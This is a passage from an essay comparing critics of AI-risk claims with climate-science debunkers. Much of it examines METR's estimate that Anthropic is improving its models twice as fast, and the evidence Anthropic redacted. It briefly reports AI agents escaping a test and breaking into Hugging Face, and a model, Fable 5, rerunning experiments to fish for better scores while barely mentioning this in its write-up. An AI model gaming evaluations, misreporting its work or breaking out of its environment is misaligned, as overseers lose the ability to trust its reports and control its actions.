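| Slow progress, 2% | 16 million | 160,000 | 300,000 | 140,000 lost |

The law is worth passing under the first forecast but not the second. The figures for the law and the treatment are invented, and the experts' medians are rough judgements, so this example is not an argument for or against any real law. But it shows why high stakes are a poor reason for critics to keep quiet. If critics find a mistake in the 10% figure and say nothing because extinction would be so terrible, legislators may pass a law that costs lives. Legislators may also reject a law that would save many more lives if critics persuade people to ignore the figure because effective altruists paid for some of the research.

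The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. This is a real difficulty with a fast-moving technology, but people can say the same about any disaster they imagine. Legislators therefore still need an estimate of how likely this one is, and critics who will check it. The stakes make careless debunking more dangerous for AI than for the climate, and accurate criticism more valuable.

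### Is it fair to speak of denial?

A sceptic about AI risk can object to the whole comparison. Asking whether critics of AI-risk claims are helping a new kind of denial assumes that the evidence for the danger is as strong as the evidence for global warming, which the critics dispute. The comparison persuades readers because they already know that the climate scientists were right.

Someone who started from the American warning about Iraq's weapons, made in the same months of 2003, would conclude that critics ought to debunk frightening official claims more often. That warning came from experts with access to secret evidence, the stakes were said to be enormous, and it was false. Choosing climate change as the example instead assumes from the start that critics should be ashamed of siding with the doubters.

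The word "denial" also works much as debunking does, by directing attention to what is wrong with the sceptics and away from their reasons. It recalls Holocaust denial, so it implies bad faith as well as error. Researchers who expect that comparison may keep their doubts to themselves, which would make their colleagues' agreement weaker evidence, because nobody can tell how many stayed silent.

Most of this objection is right. The extent of expert disagreement about AI risk is a good reason not to call LeCun or Mitchell a denier. Swoboda and colleagues use the term "AI risk skepticism" and answer the sceptics' arguments, which is better.

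But the objection doesn't rule out comparing methods. Describing the believers' interests, as Buttel and his colleagues did, would have been a poor way to find out about the climate even if the planet had been cooling. People who suspected that Washington wanted Iraq's oil could not tell from that motive whether the weapons existed. Critics can therefore take the comparison as a warning against a bad way of arguing without assuming that the danger from AI is real.

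"Denial" might still be the right word for some narrower claims. Someone who insisted that AI agents had never broken out of a test would be rejecting a well-documented event. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson accept that the event happened and blame the company. Anyone who disagrees with them has to show that better security would not have been enough.

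## How critics can respond when opponents of regulation use their arguments

Scholars who find an investor or a White House adviser repeating their arguments must decide how to respond, as scholars of climate science did in the 1990s and 2000s. Some of those scholars fell silent, some deferred to accredited experts, and some continued their work regardless of who benefited. Others explicitly stated the limits of their criticism when they published it. Latour wanted critics to assemble instead of debunk. Critics of AI-risk claims could take any of these approaches, but each has drawbacks.

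### Silence

Most of the constructivists who had questioned global warming in the early 1990s dropped the subject within a few years. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and William Catton rejected the constructivist approach altogether, which Demeritt attributes to its political implications. They wrote that if people see global change as mainly a social construction, it "poses little threat to the future of our species". Their concern is a good reason to choose words carefully, but rejecting a method for its political effects comes close to judging it by who benefits from it.

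Staying silent can also help the people it is meant to thwart. Demeritt reports that in 2003 the Bush White House demanded so many changes to a report on the state of the environment that government scientists cut nearly everything about climate change. They feared that officials would otherwise add caveats that created uncertainty where there was essentially none. The cuts kept a misleading passage out of print, but readers learned almost nothing about the climate from the report.

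In the dispute over AI, critics would achieve even less by staying silent, because Andreessen can make his case without scholars. The companies would also escape scrutiny from some of their best-informed critics. Somebody has to point out that a cloud provider has invested in the developer that rents its computers, or that a lab tested dangerous agents without basic security. These criticisms are just as accurate when an opponent of regulation also dislikes the lab.

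### Deference

In *Global Warming and Sociology* (2008), the Australian sociologist Constance Lever-Tracy complained that mainstream sociologists had neglected the climate. She wanted them to accept what accredited climate scientists said about warming and work with those scientists on its social causes and effects. Reiner Grundmann and Nico Stehr replied in *Climate Change: What Role for Sociology?* (2010) that this gave natural scientists too much authority.

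Each side is right about a different question. Sociologists don't measure global temperatures themselves, and Buttel was wrong to overrule the scientists who do. But how much warming is too much, and who should pay to prevent it, depend on values as well as physics. These are political choices, and it would be a mistake for sociologists to defer to physicists on them too.

With AI, even factual questions are hard to leave to the accredited experts, because it isn't clear who they are. Hinton and LeCun disagree about extinction, and many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought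 this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was consistent with the company's best guess, but readers who deferred to it couldn't tell how close that guess was to two.

### Carrying on

Grundmann and Stehr thought sociologists should keep studying climate science critically, and they accepted the drawback that sceptics might misuse the results. Fuller went much further. He was pleased that deniers had picked up his field's arguments and doesn't seem to have seen this as a drawback.

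UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay from an art and design school in Karlsruhe, is an example of a critic continuing to debunk claims about AI. It calls the central claim of an open letter on AI risk "nonsense" and says that companies use the term "AI" to hype software that can't do what they promise. It describes ChatGPT as a text generator that the letter's promoters are trying to pass off as a step towards AGI. The essay also warns that such software is often dangerous when companies put it into mainstream products before it is ready, but an investor who opposes regulation could leave out that warning and quote its other claims.

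The warning about unfinished products is justified, and a critic who had stopped speaking out would not have made it. The remark about text generators is weaker, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also worked by generating text, including commands that computers carried out. Continuing to criticize does little harm when the criticism is accurate, but people who like the conclusion of a careless criticism are the least likely to check it.

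### Writing the limits into the critique

Wynne wrote in the 1990s that he was not suggesting the threats to the climate "do not really exist", and in 2010 he again distinguished his approach from denial. A critic of AI-risk claims could be more specific. Someone who has traced the donors behind a research field might write that the study covers who paid for the research, that it doesn't examine whether engineers can control AI agents, and that its findings would be the same whether or not they can. The last clause is the most useful because it makes clear that the study gives readers no reason to change their estimate of the danger. Vertesi and colleagues came close to this when they wrote that their argument holds "whether or not AGI appears", though they then called safety a decoy.

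An opponent can leave out the disclaimer when quoting a critic. The disclaimer also doesn't help a critic who contradicts it two pages later, and readers learn to skip it when every article in a field opens with the same one. More generally, Demeritt observes that in the climate dispute, a small group of sceptics with millions from the fossil-fuel industry did much of the work of exposing scientific uncertainty. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had hoped that seeing this uncertainty would lead the public to take back control of decisions from technical experts. A critic who is candid about the limits may therefore give better-funded people material to use, but one who hides them will look dishonest when somebody finds them, and opponents can use that too.

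### What Latour's readers have done with AI

Latour's answer was that critics should assemble rather than debunk, treating facts as matters of concern. Writers on AI have used this idea mostly to describe AI systems. *Caring Trouble and Musical AI* (2023) uses "matters of fact" and "matters of concern" to examine Holly+, a system that turns other people's music into the voice of the musician Holly Herndon. It adds "matters of care", the philosopher María Puig de la Bellacasa's term, for seeking out the histories and values in a system. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024) cites Latour's essay in discussing how humanities scholars should study AI.

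In *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, Venturini (2023), a sociologist who knew Latour, asked what Latour would have made of generative AI. He found only one paper that Latour had devoted to AI, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. In it, Latour imagines a Turing test for shovelling, which anyone could judge because a mechanical digger moves tons and a worker with a spade moves kilos. Latour says people build machines to be more powerful than themselves, and asks why they should conclude from this that the machines are escaping them.

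Venturini agrees, arguing that an AI system depends on electricity, chips, data and many human workers, and that in the history of technology "nothing ever breaks free from anything". Venturini therefore thinks that a singularity, in which AI breaks free of its makers, is improbable, and that the real risks come from the industry that sells people's attention. Venturini also suspects that Latour would have considered AI a distraction from the ecological crisis.

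Venturini's description of what AI depends on is a good start at assembling, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it, because people don't necessarily control what depends on them. A king depends on farmers for every meal, but the farmers may still have to obey him. OpenAI's agents depended entirely on OpenAI's computers when they did things that nobody at OpenAI wanted. Venturini was writing in 2023 and could not have known this, but a rule that nothing ever breaks free would have led to the same conclusion whatever the agents did. Latour complained about critics who had their answer before they looked, and his followers can make the same mistake.

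Scholars who assemble may also have little say over what they study. *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, a post for the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), observes that many scholars depend on research money that funders have reserved for AI. Governments, journalists and universities have also decided in advance that AI matters. This gives scholars plenty of controversies to map, but it lets funders decide which technologies deserve public attention and leaves scholars less time to study other subjects.

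### Debunking the METR estimate

The difference between debunking and assembling is easiest to see in a single claim. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused most of the speed-up.

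A debunker would start with the financial interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay more for a company whose products are improving twice as fast. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, and one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer. The debunker would conclude that the estimate is an advertisement and that anyone frightened by it has fallen for the marketing.

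The facts in this argument are true, though it omits that the team member declined the offer and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. The August report seems to count against the argument, since a company that wanted to impress investors would hardly have told the public "not yet by a factor of 2" when it privately thought two was plausible. But the debunker can explain the low figure too, because a company might well prefer to stay below its own early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

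Both motives are believable, but they push the figure in opposite directions, so readers can't use them to tell whether it is too high or too low. Like the roofer's commission, the share sale is at most a reason for readers to return to what they believed before. The share sale is also a poor explanation of METR's conduct, because in May METR (2026) had told Anthropic that the section on automated research in its February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey used in that section was little evidence of the overall risk.

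### Assembling the METR estimate

An assembler, in Latour's sense, would first ask where the figure came from. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied nearly all of this evidence. The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

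| What METR reported | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's models on the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. The first explanation would mean that the recent acceleration was smaller than it looked.

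The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), who is very worried about AI, concedes in the commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is hard to sustain once the unreleased models are included. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This evidence also came from METR, so it adds data from the same evaluator.

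Anthropic could also redact any non-public information without METR's consent, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the cuts and list what they covered, which included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. The stated reason is credible, since a company that has found a faster way to train models would obviously want to keep it from competitors. Someone worried about a race might want that too. But the same cuts would also hide a weak argument, and outsiders can't tell whether they did. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

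### How Epoch's tests bear on it

The research group Epoch AI tested something close to METR's question from outside. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for the fact that its method slowed training. Newer models that had probably read about the human method still failed to match it.

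Epoch's test is consistent with METR's findings. Suppose AI could do half of a research team's work instantly and none of the other half. The team would progress twice as fast, but the AI could never complete a project alone. METR reported much the same thing, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Epoch's test is therefore evidence against reading "twice as fast" as "AI now improves itself". It is weaker evidence about how much AI helps a human researcher, and no direct evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models.

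Owen and Bye also found that both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would improve their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training), but barely mentioned them in its write-up. A critic who assembles, in Latour's sense, could look for omissions like this. If Anthropic's staff had relied on such write-ups to judge how much AI was helping them, they might have overestimated the help. METR could ask which of the internal figures a person had checked.

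*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a second test, which scored AI on the group's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models averaged 65%. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier, smaller attempt. The two results suggest that AI is improving quickly at ordinary office work, though the tasks and grading differed between the tests.

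A critic can also examine METR's methods without guessing at its motives. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* does this for a better-known METR measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times came from a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. These objections don't necessarily apply to the Anthropic estimate, but METR could answer both with better data.

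### What access would make the estimate sturdier

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public, but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

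Byrne's distinction is a good one. MPs can't recalculate an index, but they could appoint someone who can, and that person would be a second inspector rather than just a second signature on the first inspector's report. Mowshowitz passes on the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. It would also help if Anthropic restored the check on its computing power and if an evaluator chose which internal data to examine. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way of tracking the automation of AI research, named after the US government's database of what each job involves. If every developer reported on the same list of tasks, nobody would need to rely on one company's index.

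### What a regulator could do with each result

The debunker's finding that Anthropic benefits from the estimate has one good use, which is that a financial regulator could require the company to document any claim it makes to investors about its pace of improvement. A legislator who has learned only this still can't tell whether to act, because it gives no reason to prefer a speed-up factor of one to a factor of three.

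The assembler's result is more useful because it identifies gaps that a law could close. Legislators could give evaluators a right to the evidence, so that access no longer depended on the company's goodwill. They could also require companies to publish their central estimate and its range instead of a phrase such as "not yet by a factor of 2".

They could also find flaws in a proposal before passing it. According to White's letter, Dario Amodei wants legislation to include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. If the law allowed 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would be breaking it on METR's main measure, at 1.9, but could cite METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, and say that the industry was complying. A speed limit needs an agreed way to measure speed, and there isn't one yet. The debunker's suspicion is useful here, because a company's interests suggest which of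 its figures to check first.

An opponent of regulation could exploit the assembled account, which covers the figure 1.1, the missing evidence and Anthropic's admission that others can't easily verify the work. Demeritt describes how the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, used a law on data quality to challenge an official assessment of climate change. The institute argued that "hypotheses must be verified by observed data before they can be regarded as facts". A lobbyist could make the same argument about METR's estimate and ask Congress to wait.

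But anyone who makes that argument has to address the rest of the account. The range runs from 1.1 to 3, so uncertainty is no reason to assume the low end. The obvious remedy for missing evidence is to let somebody examine it. An opponent who complains that nobody can verify the figure, but resists a law that would allow verification, is doing what Luntz advised, and the public can see that. The debunker's version offers no such check, because it gives the opponent a conclusion and no reason to ask for anything more.

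Another opponent might accept the estimate and argue that a country whose leading lab has doubled its pace shouldn't slow down while China catches up. Critics can't rule out this argument however they describe the evidence, because the disagreement is about policy. People who fear AI can also claim more than the evidence supports. Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. They relied on METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which METR had called substantially uncertain.

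Assembling takes longer than debunking and can make critics less independent. Anyone can point out a share sale in an afternoon, whereas METR needed eleven weeks and Anthropic's permission. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator in that position may soften a criticism without noticing. Critics who have never asked a company for anything don't have this problem, so they are well placed to complain about the redactions and the dropped check, as long as they don't claim to know what the missing pages contain.
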